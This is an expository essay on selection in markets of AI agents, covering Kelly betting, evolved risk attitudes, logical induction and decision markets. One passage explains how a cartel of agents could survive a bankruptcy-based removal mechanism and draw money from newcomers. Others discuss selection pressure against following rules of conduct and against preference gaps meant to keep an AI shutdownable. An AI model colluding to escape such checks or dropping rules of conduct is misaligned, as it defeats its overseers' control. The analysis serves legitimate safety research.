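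Lettau and Uhlig applied the argument to a puzzle about household spending. In standard theory, a household that receives a one-off bonus spreads it over many years, so its spending barely changes at first. Real households respond more strongly to temporary income. A rule such as "spend freely when there is plenty of money" could gain strength because it acts only when the household is well off, while a more careful rule also has to deal with lean periods. As they put it, bad decisions in good times can "feel better" than good ones in bad times. Their model produced excessive spending even when the optimal rule was available. They offered this as a candidate explanation and did not show that real households learn this way.

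To remove the bias, the system has to compare rules within each state. Uhlig and Lettau say that this correction requires solving the dynamic program, which means working out the value of every state under the best plan. This is easy with two states, but Blocks World has too many to enumerate.

Howitt and Özak found a faster solution to the spending problem by giving up competition between rules. Their simulated consumer has a single rule, *planned spending = α + β × wealth*, and adjusts its two coefficients (this *β* is not the discount factor) after comparing the value of one more unit of spending in successive periods. Suppose the value of an extra unit is 1 divided by the amount spent, and the consumer discounts the next period by 5%. If it planned to spend 20 in one period and then spends 10 in the next, an extra unit was worth 0.05 in the first period and 0.095 in the second, so it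 should have saved more. After 500 periods, the consumer had a better than 90% chance of coming within 0.5% of the optimal policy, measured in equivalent consumption. An earlier trial-and-error method needed about four million periods to find a good rule reliably. The improvement depends on knowing the value of extra spending, and many tasks provide no such measure.

An auction can reduce good state bias if bids vary with the state, because an agent that acts only in good states then has to pay more for them. The fixed bids in Economy of Minds give less protection. Suppose easy and hard situations are equally common, and a general agent earns 10 in easy ones and 4 in hard ones. Its average income is 7, so it can afford to bid just under that. A narrow agent that earns 8 in easy situations can bid 7.2 and win them at a profit. The general agent then wins only the hard situations, pays nearly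 7 for an income of 4, and goes bankrupt. The easy situations now go to an agent that earns 8 in them, when the general agent earned 10. A copy of the general agent that bid only in easy situations could win them back, but the language model would have to write it first.

### Speculative bids

Qi and colleagues also considered letting bids change with experience, but they cite a finding by Baum that adaptive bids can produce inflationary speculative bubbles. Bubbles can form because most agents earn their income from other agents' bids rather than directly from the world. Suppose the last agent in a chain starts paying 12 for a state that leads to a reward of 9. The agent before it expects to sell for 12, so it can raise its own bid to 11, and earlier agents can raise theirs too. The last agent loses 3 each time, but with a balance of 30 it can continue for ten rounds. Meanwhile, the agents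 before it look more valuable than they are. If the system copies its richest agents, it may copy some that profited only from the bubble.

Economy of Minds fixes each agent's bid, so an agent that overbids goes bankrupt instead of adjusting its bid to match other agents' mistakes. The drawback is that the market can change a price only by replacing agents. Qi and colleagues tried other bidding rules but give no figures for them, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

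### Cartels

Bankruptcy is also Economy of Minds' main defence against agents that try to take control by overbidding. Qi and colleagues proved that the system eventually removes an agent if its bid exceeds its expected income by at least a fixed margin in every recurring situation where it can act. The agent loses money if it keeps winning, and the rent bankrupts it if it stops. Like Theorem 1, the proof makes the demanding assumption that the distribution of payoffs does not change.

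They call such an agent "malicious", but they define the term only by the agent's bids. An agent that overbids in some situations and makes up the loss in others may survive. An agent that does harm without reducing anyone's payments may also survive, because neither the reward nor the next bid reflects the harm.

Several agents acting together are harder to remove. For a coalition, payments between members cancel out, so the change in its total wealth, before rent, is

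*rewards to members + payments from outsiders − payments to outsiders and to the system*

Suppose agent X opens a task and pays 2 to the system. Agent Y then bids 20 for the next step, pays that to X, and earns a reward of 5. X has gained 18 and Y has lost 15, so together they are 3 better off. If X can return at least 15 to Y outside the auction, both can survive. An honest competitor could have earned 9 from the same step, but would have to bid more than 20 to act and would lose more than 11.

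The rule that guarantees every newcomer a trial makes this worse, because it can transfer newcomers' money to the cartel. A newcomer has to outbid Y in its first auction, so it might pay 20.2 to X and earn 9. If its starting wealth covers the 11.2 loss, the newcomer remains solvent and the cartel keeps the payment.

Qi and colleagues proved that a coalition disappears if every group of its members that could remain loses money on average when dealing with the outside. They acknowledge that a cartel may otherwise persist or even become a monopoly. Agents in Economy of Minds have no obvious way to form the cartel in the example, because their bids are fixed and the system makes all the payments. Agents that could choose their bids or send each other money would have more opportunity to form one. The lemmas contain no remedy for a profitable cartel, and none of the reported experiments introduces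 one.

### An agent with all the tools

Qi and colleagues tested whether a single agent would take over. In the financial research task, they added a generalist with access to all four tools to a population of specialists with one tool each. The number of generalists rose briefly around the 11th and 12th of the 30 training tasks, then fell back to one and stayed there. Meanwhile, the two types of specialist that handled company filings and web search grew to about five to eight agents each.

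The evolved prompts may explain this. The generalist accumulated broad advice, such as breaking the question into parts, covering every period and keeping accounting definitions consistent. The filings specialist learned to avoid specific mistakes, such as using a figure for the wrong fiscal year or confusing part of a company with the whole. Qi and colleagues conclude that the market rewards agents that are precise in a particular situation.

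Good state bias is another possible explanation. The generalist made the same fixed bid in easy and hard situations, while a specialist could wake up only where it expected to do well. Specialists could therefore displace a generalist that was just as good or better at the same steps. Counting the agents of each type can't distinguish between these explanations, because that would require comparing the two types in identical situations.

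The result is reassuring about one way a monopoly might form, but it comes from one domain and 30 training tasks. The generalist had more tools than its rivals but not a better model. A single agent with all the tools had scored below the market's average on this benchmark, so the generalist was not an especially strong candidate for a monopoly. MATH would be a harder test, because such an agent scored above the market's average there.

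## Beliefs and attitudes to risk that survival favours

An agent can also go bankrupt by staking too much on good bets. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly on an event that has a 60% chance of happening, and each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. Each unit staked earns 0.2 on average, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything every time, and its expected wealth grows by 20% a round. But a single loss ruins it, and its chance of winning ten times in a row is only 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). The average after ten rounds is high because the few agents that win every bet multiply their wealth by 1,024.

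### The Kelly rule

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Let *f* be the share of its wealth that the agent stakes. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over a long series, about 60% of the rounds are wins, so the growth rate per round is

*G(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)*

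The logarithms appear because gains and losses multiply. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, which averages out over many rounds. *G* is highest where its slope is zero:

*0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f)*

The solution is *f* = 0.2, so the agent should stake 20% of its wealth. For any even-odds bet that wins with probability *p* above one half, the best fraction to stake is 2*p* − 1.

| Share staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round |
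|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

An agent that stakes 20% of its wealth each round typically turns 100 units into about 750 after 100 rounds, while one that stakes 40% typically loses money slowly, even though the bet favours it.

Kelly showed that an agent with the best stake will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of any agent that stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead. This holds however the agent values money. An agent that stakes 20% out of habit does as well as one that calculated that 20% was best. After long selection by wealth, the surviving agents would therefore look cautious, even though nobody had rewarded caution.

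The agent can also follow the same rule without holding money back, by betting 60% of its wealth on the event and 40% against it. At even odds, this has the same effect as staking 20% on the event. More generally, if the bookmaker takes no cut, an agent that spreads all its wealth over the possible outcomes should divide it in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds.

### Risks that strike everyone at once

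Biological populations also grow by multiplication. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that the attitude to risk that natural selection favours depends on whether a risk affects individuals separately or all together.

Suppose one type of organism always leaves 2 offspring, while a risky type leaves either 1 or 3.6 with equal chance. If each risky organism's outcome is independent of the others', about half of a large population leaves 1 and half leaves 3.6, so the population grows by a factor of about 2.3 per generation. After ten generations, each original member of the risky type has about 4,100 descendants on average, compared with 1,024 for the safe type.

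Now suppose the weather affects all gamblers alike, so that in any generation they all leave 1 offspring or all leave 3.6. After five good and five bad generations, each gambler has 3.6⁵, or about 605, descendants. The long-run growth factor per generation is the geometric mean, √(1 × 3.6), or about 1.9, so the safe type grows faster. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) shows that selection maximises the average number of offspring when risks are separate, and the average logarithm of that number when they are shared.

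The favoured type can therefore make choices that look irrational for an individual. A shared gamble on 1.1 or 4 offspring is better for any one organism than a separate gamble on 1 or 3.6, because both outcomes are higher and the chances are the same. But selection favours organisms that choose the separate gamble, because its growth factor is 2.3, while the shared gamble's is about 2.1.

In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes reached the apparently different result that shared risks to the growth rate are neutral in a model of continuously growing populations. Robson and Samuelson explain that the results do not conflict. The shared gamble on 1 or 3.6 offspring amounts to a growth rate of 0 or 1.28 per generation, which averages 0.64. The safe type's rate is 0.69, so it grows faster even without a penalty for shared risk. Sharing the risk seems to carry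 a penalty only if the comparison starts from the average of the growth factors. In a continuous model, a real penalty returns when there is a delay between birth and reproduction.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply the argument to copies of an AI agent. Each copy can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. The same action is rewarded for every copy in a generation, and copies that take the other action leave no successors.

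An individual copy does best by always completing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards following the rule instead, which comes after five generations on average. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, the same split Kelly's gambler would use. If each rewarded copy leaves two successors, this lineage grows by about 21% per generation in the long run, while one that splits its copies evenly never grows. With the 80/20 split, individual copies succeed only 68% of the time, rather than 80%.

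More copies should complete the task when they share less of the risk. Brennan and colleagues calculate that the best share is 88% if all copies face the same state half the time and each copy's state varies separately the rest of the time. If they face the same state one time in ten, the best share is 97%, and if they never do, every copy should complete the task. The best share for fully shared risk also rises, from 80% to 89%, if a copy that wrongly completes the task still leaves a tenth of the usual number of successors.

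Selection under shared risk therefore favours a varied population, whose members need not be cautious. But in a test environment that only ever rewards completing the task, the lineage that grows fastest never follows the rule. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, all 20 agents received the same problem each round, so part of their risk was shared.

### How a market of bettors learns

Betting also selects among beliefs, because agents that misjudge probabilities lose money to those that judge them better. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analysed a market in which all traders use the Kelly rule. The traders buy and sell a share that pays 1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. If each trader *i* believes the event has probability *pᵢ* and holds a share *wᵢ* of the total wealth, supply equals demand at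 the price

*p = Σ wᵢpᵢ*

The price is thus the average belief, weighted by wealth. If the event occurs, trader *i*'s new share of the wealth is

*wᵢ′ = wᵢpᵢ / p*

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, with wealth in place of the probability that a trader is right. If two traders each hold half the wealth, and the first gives the event a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.4, the price is 0.55. If the event occurs, the first trader's share rises to 0.5 × 0.7/0.55, or about 64%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the first trader the same 64% chance of being right.

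In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders equal wealth and random fixed beliefs about the probability of an event. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, wealth was concentrated among traders who put its probability at about two-thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs almost exactly matched the one that Bayes' rule gives for 10 successes in 15 trials, even though no trader had updated their beliefs.

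A weaker form of the result holds even when no trader's belief is right. A forecast's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a lower total is better. For any sequence of events, even one an adversary chooses, the market's total exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's initial share of the wealth. With 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the difference is at most 4.6, however many rounds they play. Logical induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computation, also sets probabilities through a market of traders.

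Brennan and colleagues show that copying can take the place of betting. If each of many lineages keeps a fixed share of its copies on the task, selection among them also changes their sizes according to Bayes' rule. The population's average behaviour then tracks what the environment has rewarded, even though no lineage changes how it behaves. This only works for behaviour that some lineage already has.

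### When accurate beliefs win

Real traders need not follow the Kelly rule, so economists have asked how far markets move wealth to traders with accurate beliefs. The idea that markets do this is called the market selection hypothesis. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, describes a 1992 result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley. If all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody does this, the richest traders are not necessarily the most accurate.

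For example, if the bet with a 60% chance of winning pays fixed even odds, a trader who knows the true probability but stakes half its wealth loses about 3.4% a round in the long run. A trader who wrongly puts the probability at 55% and applies the Kelly rule to that belief stakes 10% and gains 1.5% a round.

Saving matters as much as accuracy. Suppose two traders use the Kelly rule, one with the correct belief of 60% and the other with a wrong belief of 50%. The error costs the second trader about 2% a period relative to the first. But if the first reinvests 95% of its wealth each period and consumes the rest, while the second reinvests 98%, the second gains about 3.1% a period from saving more. The accurate trader's wealth then falls by 1.1% a period relative to its rival's, and after 100 periods the ratio is typically a third of what it was.

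Later work studied traders who plan their saving and investment to maximise their own expected utility. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that, in complete markets, these traders' survival depends only on their beliefs and how heavily they discount the future. In a complete market, traders can buy or sell a claim on any possible future event. Sandroni had already found that, among equally patient traders, all survivors have accurate expectations.

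Blume and Easley (2007) give the intuition in *Market Competition and Selection*. A trader who is certain that a coin is fair thinks it impossible that heads will come up 60% of the time forever. It would therefore sell everything it would own in that future in exchange for more in the futures it considers possible. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time, the trader ends up with nothing.

In these models, attitudes to risk have no effect on survival. This limits the claim that markets favour cautious agents, because a trader who plans ahead can adjust its saving as well as its bets. An agent that follows a fixed staking rule is closer to the traders in the 1992 model, where survival depends on the rule. The later result is also limited, because Kogan, Ross and colleagues show that the hypothesis holds if either the economy's resources or traders' aversion to risk is bounded, but not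 much more generally.

Wrong beliefs can also survive when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley describe traders whose irrational optimism about an asset pushes up its price. Traders with accurate beliefs may respond by consuming more now and saving less, which is rational for them but eventually leaves them with no wealth. Coury and Sciubba found that a range of beliefs survives in incomplete markets, including some that never approach the truth.

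The internal markets that assign the right to act are very incomplete in this sense. Agents in the Hayek machine or Economy of Minds can bid for the next step, but they cannot trade a claim that pays out if another agent's work later fails. An agent that correctly expects a rival to fail cannot profit from that belief, so these theorems give little assurance that wealth will flow to the agents with the best judgment.

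Even when a market successfully selects the most accurate trader, it can end up less accurate than it could be. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that traders' opposite errors can cancel out, and that a market loses this benefit if only one trader is left with wealth. If two equally rich traders put the probability of an event at 0.5 and 0.72 and the true probability is 0.6, their average of 0.61 is more accurate than either belief. But in the long run, the wealth goes to the trader who believes 0.5.

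### Measuring the risk attitudes of evolved agents

Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, evolved artificial agents and measured their risk attitudes directly. Each agent inherited a number *χ* between 0 and 1 and played one gamble in its life. It received a payoff of 1/*χ* with probability *χ*, and nothing otherwise. An agent with *χ* = 1 got 1 for certain, while one with *χ* = 0.1 had a one in ten chance of getting 10. The average payoff was 1 for every *χ*. Agents left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and 1% of offspring received a new random *χ*.

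Without selection on risk, *χ* should have averaged 0.5. In populations of 100, it averaged 0.69 over 1,000 runs after 950 generations. Populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference for safety.

These risks were separate, so in a large population selection would neither favour nor penalise them. In a small one, a lucky agent's win noticeably raises the total payoff, which reduces the agent's share of it. Suppose 99 agents earn 1 each and one gambler wins 10. The gambler then gets 10 of the 109 units, or 9.2% of the next generation, instead of the 10% it would get if the total had stayed at 100. Because it wins only one time in ten, its average share is 0.92%, compared with 1% for a safe agent. In a population of 10,000, the difference is less than 0.1% of the safe agent's share.

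Hintze and colleagues split a population of 16,384 agents into 128 groups that exchanged members, and the agents still became risk-averse at every migration rate tested. Search systems that keep separate "islands" of programs, as AlphaEvolve does, could favour caution in the same way if their scores depend partly on luck. Risk aversion weakened when agents received a guaranteed payoff on top of the gamble or played it many times in a lifetime, although populations of 50 still evolved some risk aversion with ten gambles per life.

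Agents that learn from experience can develop more complicated attitudes to risk. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports tests on 100,000 agents from the last generation of 100 simulations. Each agent made 500 choices between two options with the same average payoff, one more variable than the other. When the payoffs were mostly gains, more agents preferred the steadier option, and the largest group chose it almost every time. Among agents whose ancestors had faced at least one task that rewarded risk-taking, the overall pattern resembled prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people avoid risk when they expect gains and accept it when they expect losses.

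Such caution can make agents miss the best rewards. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review, describes simulations by Arbilly and colleagues in which the best food was rare and hard to get. Risk-averse agents gave up on it after early failures, but agents that copied successful foragers could find it without failing first.

Population size affects which model selection favours, as well as attitudes to risk. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models played a game in which a group had to reach a shared target. Selection within a single group favoured the model that contributed least, because it only had to do better than its neighbours. But with at least seven or eight agents, a different model won when the risk was moderate or high.

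### Agents that know they can go broke

Planning can also produce these attitudes, as selection does. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximise total reward but have to stop if their budget reaches zero. When the budget is small and many rounds remain, such an agent plays safe so that it can keep earning, but when few rounds remain, it gambles because it cannot lose more than it has.

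In their example, an assistant has one answer left to give a customer and a budget of 10 units of goodwill.

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average when losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for anyone who bears the full loss, but the agent chooses the very detailed one. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not deter the agent, because it would still lose only 10. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the designer has to make a safe alternative more rewarding, and this works only if that alternative cannot lead to the same bad result.

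Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a choice between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal chance. The models started with $1. With three rounds to play, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI o3) chose the gold coin when they had plenty of time to think. OpenAI o3 calculated an expected final wealth of $6.88 for starting with gold and $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds to play, all five models chose silver. The researchers present this as a qualitative check, and it does not measure how often models behave this way.

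### Expected value, caution and patience

A company that runs many agents on separate tasks often wants to maximise expected value. Suppose it gives 10,000 agents $100 each for a single even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. If all of them stake everything and their luck is independent, the company can expect to earn about $200,000 and will almost certainly earn between $170,000 and $230,000. If each stakes 20%, it can expect about $40,000. Agents that evolved by compounding their own wealth would be much too cautious for this job.

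The mismatch also occurs in ordinary firms. Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm pays out any earnings above a certain level, so it never builds enough reserves to rule out ruin, and a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. The firms most likely to survive are not those that maximise expected profit for their owners.

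Regular refills of money change the result. Kelly considered a gambler who may bet one dollar a week but may not reinvest the winnings. That gambler should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. In the example, this earns an average of 20 cents a week, compared with 4 cents for staking a fifth of the dollar. A designer who wants agents to maximise expected value can give them a fresh budget for each task and select them on average profit over many independent tasks. But the budget has to cover the full loss, or agents will favour gambles whose worst results fall on someone else.

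Copying the richest agent after only a few rounds favours gamblers. Suppose ten agents stake everything on each bet and ten stake 20%, and each agent independently has a 60% chance of doubling its stake. After three rounds, an agent that stakes everything has a 21.6% chance of having won every bet and multiplied its wealth by eight, while the others can at most multiply theirs by 1.73. The chance that the richest agent is a gambler is 91% after three rounds, but only 6% after ten. Frequent copying of the top performer can therefore spread recklessness through a population in which caution would win in the long run.

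How often agents are replaced also affects their patience. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that when risks are independent across agents, evolution favours discounting the future at the population's growth rate plus its death rate. Shared risks to survival make the favoured type more impatient. In a population of constant size that loses 10% of its agents each round, whatever they do, a benefit ten rounds away counts for little more than a third of the same benefit now. A designer who wants agents to invest in slow projects would have to replace them less often. Markets in which wealth compounds encourage patience instead, since they favour traders who save more.

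Wealth becomes a less reliable guide to accuracy when tasks change. Suppose two equally rich Kelly bettors believe an event has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and it occurs in 60 of the first 100 rounds. The first bettor is then about 3,300 times as rich as the second (1.5²⁰). If the true probability drops to 0.4, it takes roughly another 100 rounds for the two to be equally rich again. The market may never adjust if the system has already removed the second bettor.

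Smaller bets make a market's price more responsive to recent events. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders that staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. Wealth stayed more evenly spread, and each round counted 4% less towards the price than the one after it. When the true probability was constant, this made the price noisier than it needed to be, so the best stake for the market as a whole depends on how often the task changes.

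## Treating a market as the model of a single agent

Prices in a market of Kelly bettors can update by Bayes' rule even if no trader ever changes its beliefs. Several theories use this idea to model a single agent as a group of traders, and infer the agent's beliefs and choices from the market's prices. These models suggest which dispositions to expect in an agent that works like a market, even if nobody designed it as one.

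They belong to a wider programme that Wentworth (2021) describes in *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the kinds of agent that evolution, training or competition for profit tend to produce in a broad class of environments. The best-known examples are coherence theorems. They show that an agent either acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, or follows a strategy that some alternative beats. The Kelly rule is another example.

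Many of these theorems show that one strategy is better than another but don't cover selection, so the reader is left to assume that selection will find the better one. That assumption can fail, as it did when the Hayek machine got stuck on Rubik's cube.

### Committees in which every member has a veto

Wentworth tried to apply coherence theorems to financial markets and found that they did not fit. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) explains why, using the example of a committee that makes a change only if no member loses by it.

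Suppose the committee's members are Ann and Ben, and (3,1) means an outcome worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben. The committee starts at (0,0) and may be offered (3,1) and (1,3). It accepts whichever comes first, because both members gain, and then refuses the other, because one of them would lose 2. The committee is therefore biased toward the status quo, although neither Ann nor Ben is.

Nobody can drain money from this committee. To do so, a trader would have to lead it through a series of exchanges that left it where it began, but with less money. At some point Ann or Ben would have to agree to a loss.

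With only these three outcomes, a utility function could still describe the committee by giving (3,1) and (1,3) the same value. Adding a fourth outcome, (4,2), makes this impossible. The committee prefers (4,2) to (3,1), but it won't switch between (1,3) and (4,2) in either direction, because someone would lose. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, (1,3) would have the same utility as both (3,1) and (4,2), and those two cannot be equal.

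Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of outcomes, including preferences that leave some outcomes unranked against each other, as long as they are not circular. In a financial market, the distribution of wealth acts as the status quo, since traders won't agree to give their money away. Two markets with the same traders and prices can hold different portfolios because different traders got rich in the past.

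Comparing a market to a single agent works when all trade in the market is voluntary. The comparison fits Economy of Minds less well, because the highest solvent bidder acts even if this leaves the others worse off, so most agents have no veto.

### Whether a contract removes the bias

Nate Soares objected that such a committee misses easy gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) sets out the dispute. Wentworth's position is that competition removes systems that others can drain of resources, but does not select as strongly against systems that depend on their history. Soares expected capable AI systems to take free gains.

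Wentworth came to agree. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Suppose the first offer is equally likely to be (3,1) or (1,3), and the second has an 80% chance of being (4,2) and is otherwise (1,3). Under the contract, Ann promises not to veto a move from (3,1) to (1,3), and Ben promises not to veto one from (1,3) to (4,2).

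| | No contract | Both promises always bind | Ben's promise binds 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at (3,1) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ends at (1,3) | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Ends at (4,2) | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Ann's average | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Ben's average | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

If both promises always bind, Ben loses on average and won't sign. If a random draw makes Ben's promise bind only a quarter of the time, the chance of (1,3) stays the same and the contract's only effect is to replace (3,1) with (4,2), which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract exists whenever the gaps in a committee's preferences rule out a utility function. After enough contracts, the committee would behave like a single utility maximiser.

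But the contract doesn't change the committee's behaviour in the original example. With only (0,0), (3,1) and (1,3) available, the committee has no better outcome to move toward, so it still keeps whichever offer comes first. Wentworth and Lorell would call the committee a utility maximiser that is indifferent between (3,1) and (1,3).

They present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and they also list several weak points in it. It requires Ann and Ben to agree about which offers are likely, and to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd. A single agent with gaps in its preferences could avoid the loss without a contract if it looked ahead while trading. If it held (3,1) and knew it would be offered (1,3) and then (4,2), it could accept both and end up better off in every respect, even though its preferences would still have gaps.

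The argument is therefore strongest when an agent is short-sighted and an outside process, such as design, training or evolution, adjusts its preferences. This matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley proposed using gaps in an AI's preferences to make it easier to shut down. If selection tends to close such gaps, training could undo the design.

### Beliefs as prices

Wentworth's committee has preferences but no uncertainty. Logical induction uses a market to model uncertainty, particularly about facts that a reasoner could work out with enough time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about this, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the claim about the digit is true,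 it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be equally sure of both.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat probabilities as prices in a market with the following parts:

1. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence.
2. A slow process of deduction adds newly proved sentences each day.
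3. A trader is a program that sees the day number and the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. The time it needs may grow only as a fixed power of the day number.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. This calculation covers every assignment of true and false that the proofs so far have not ruled out.

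The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it. For example, a market that forever prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents is not a logical inductor, because a trader can buy one share a day and, once the proof appears, gain 50 cents every day without further risk.

Orders must also change smoothly with prices. Suppose a sentence is true only if its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is worth $1, so traders want to buy, and at 50 cents it is worth nothing, so they want to sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market. Because their orders vary smoothly, they do neither at some price in between. A logical inductor's price for such sentences approaches 50 cents.

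To show that logical inductors exist, Garrabrant and colleagues built one from three procedures. The first sets prices so that a single trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, or less than $1 in total. The second gives each trader a budget and shrinks any order that might exceed it. If a trader with a budget of $10 may already have lost $4, and its next order could lose another $12, the procedure halves the order. The third combines all the budgeted traders into one trader, which would exploit the market if any of them could. Applying the first procedure to this combined trader therefore protects the market from all of them.

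Many good habits of reasoning follow from this one criterion. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that others had wanted in such a reasoner. They designed only for the properties that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten followed. Prices converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If an efficient program can generate a series of true theorems, the market comes to price each one near $1, often long before anyone could prove it. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for later digits.

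These guarantees hold only in the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days, even the first million, does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and gives poor bounds on how long learning takes. Wentworth later showed that any logical inductor behaves like some market, so the result applies beyond their construction.

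### An auction of hypotheses

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a market that makes decisions, whereas a logical inductor only has beliefs. The agent faces a series of choices and sees only the reward for the option it takes. Each trader is a hypothesis that recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1.

In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. The winner pays no earlier agent and earns nothing from later bids, unlike the winner in a Hayek machine, so the theory covers only the reward from the current choice. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, which shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit. For example, the *i*th hypothesis could receive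 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, 0 or 1, which it cannot predict. One hypothesis recommends the certain 0.6 and promises exactly that, so it always breaks even. A second hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.9. To win, it has to bid at least 0.6 for something worth 0.5 on average, so it loses an average of at least 0.1 per trial. If the second hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/*n* in round *n*, its total allowance is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million. That covers about 75 trials on average in the first 1,000 rounds, but only about 144 in the first million.

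Oesterheld and colleagues use two conditions to define rationality for such an agent. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must have tested it often enough to show that the rewards fall short of the predictions. An agent that meets both conditions learns to earn at least as much as any guaranteed payoff it can easily identify. The allowance also keeps the agent trying options that have failed before, though less and less often.

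### Choosing by conditional prices

A decision market puts a price on each available action. Traders bet on how well things will go if the decision-maker takes that action, and the market cancels the bets if the decision-maker takes a different one. The decision-maker then chooses the action with the best price. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson traces the idea to an article he published in 1999.

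Each price estimates the average outcome given that the action is taken:

*V(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × value of outcome*

Evidential decision theory recommends choosing the action with the highest *V*. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would cause, not what it merely indicates. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Caspar Oesterheld with noticing in 2017 that decision markets follow evidential decision theory.

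The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent may take a closed box, or the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. The conditional prices are then:

- **closed box only:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- **both boxes:** 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

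A decision market therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the open box always adds $1,000. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right.

The auction of hypotheses also learns to take one box, because it evaluates an option by the rewards that have followed it. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that any learning procedure that repeats what has worked leads to evidential decision theory. Designers may therefore build in evidential decision theory without having considered which decision theory their agent should follow.

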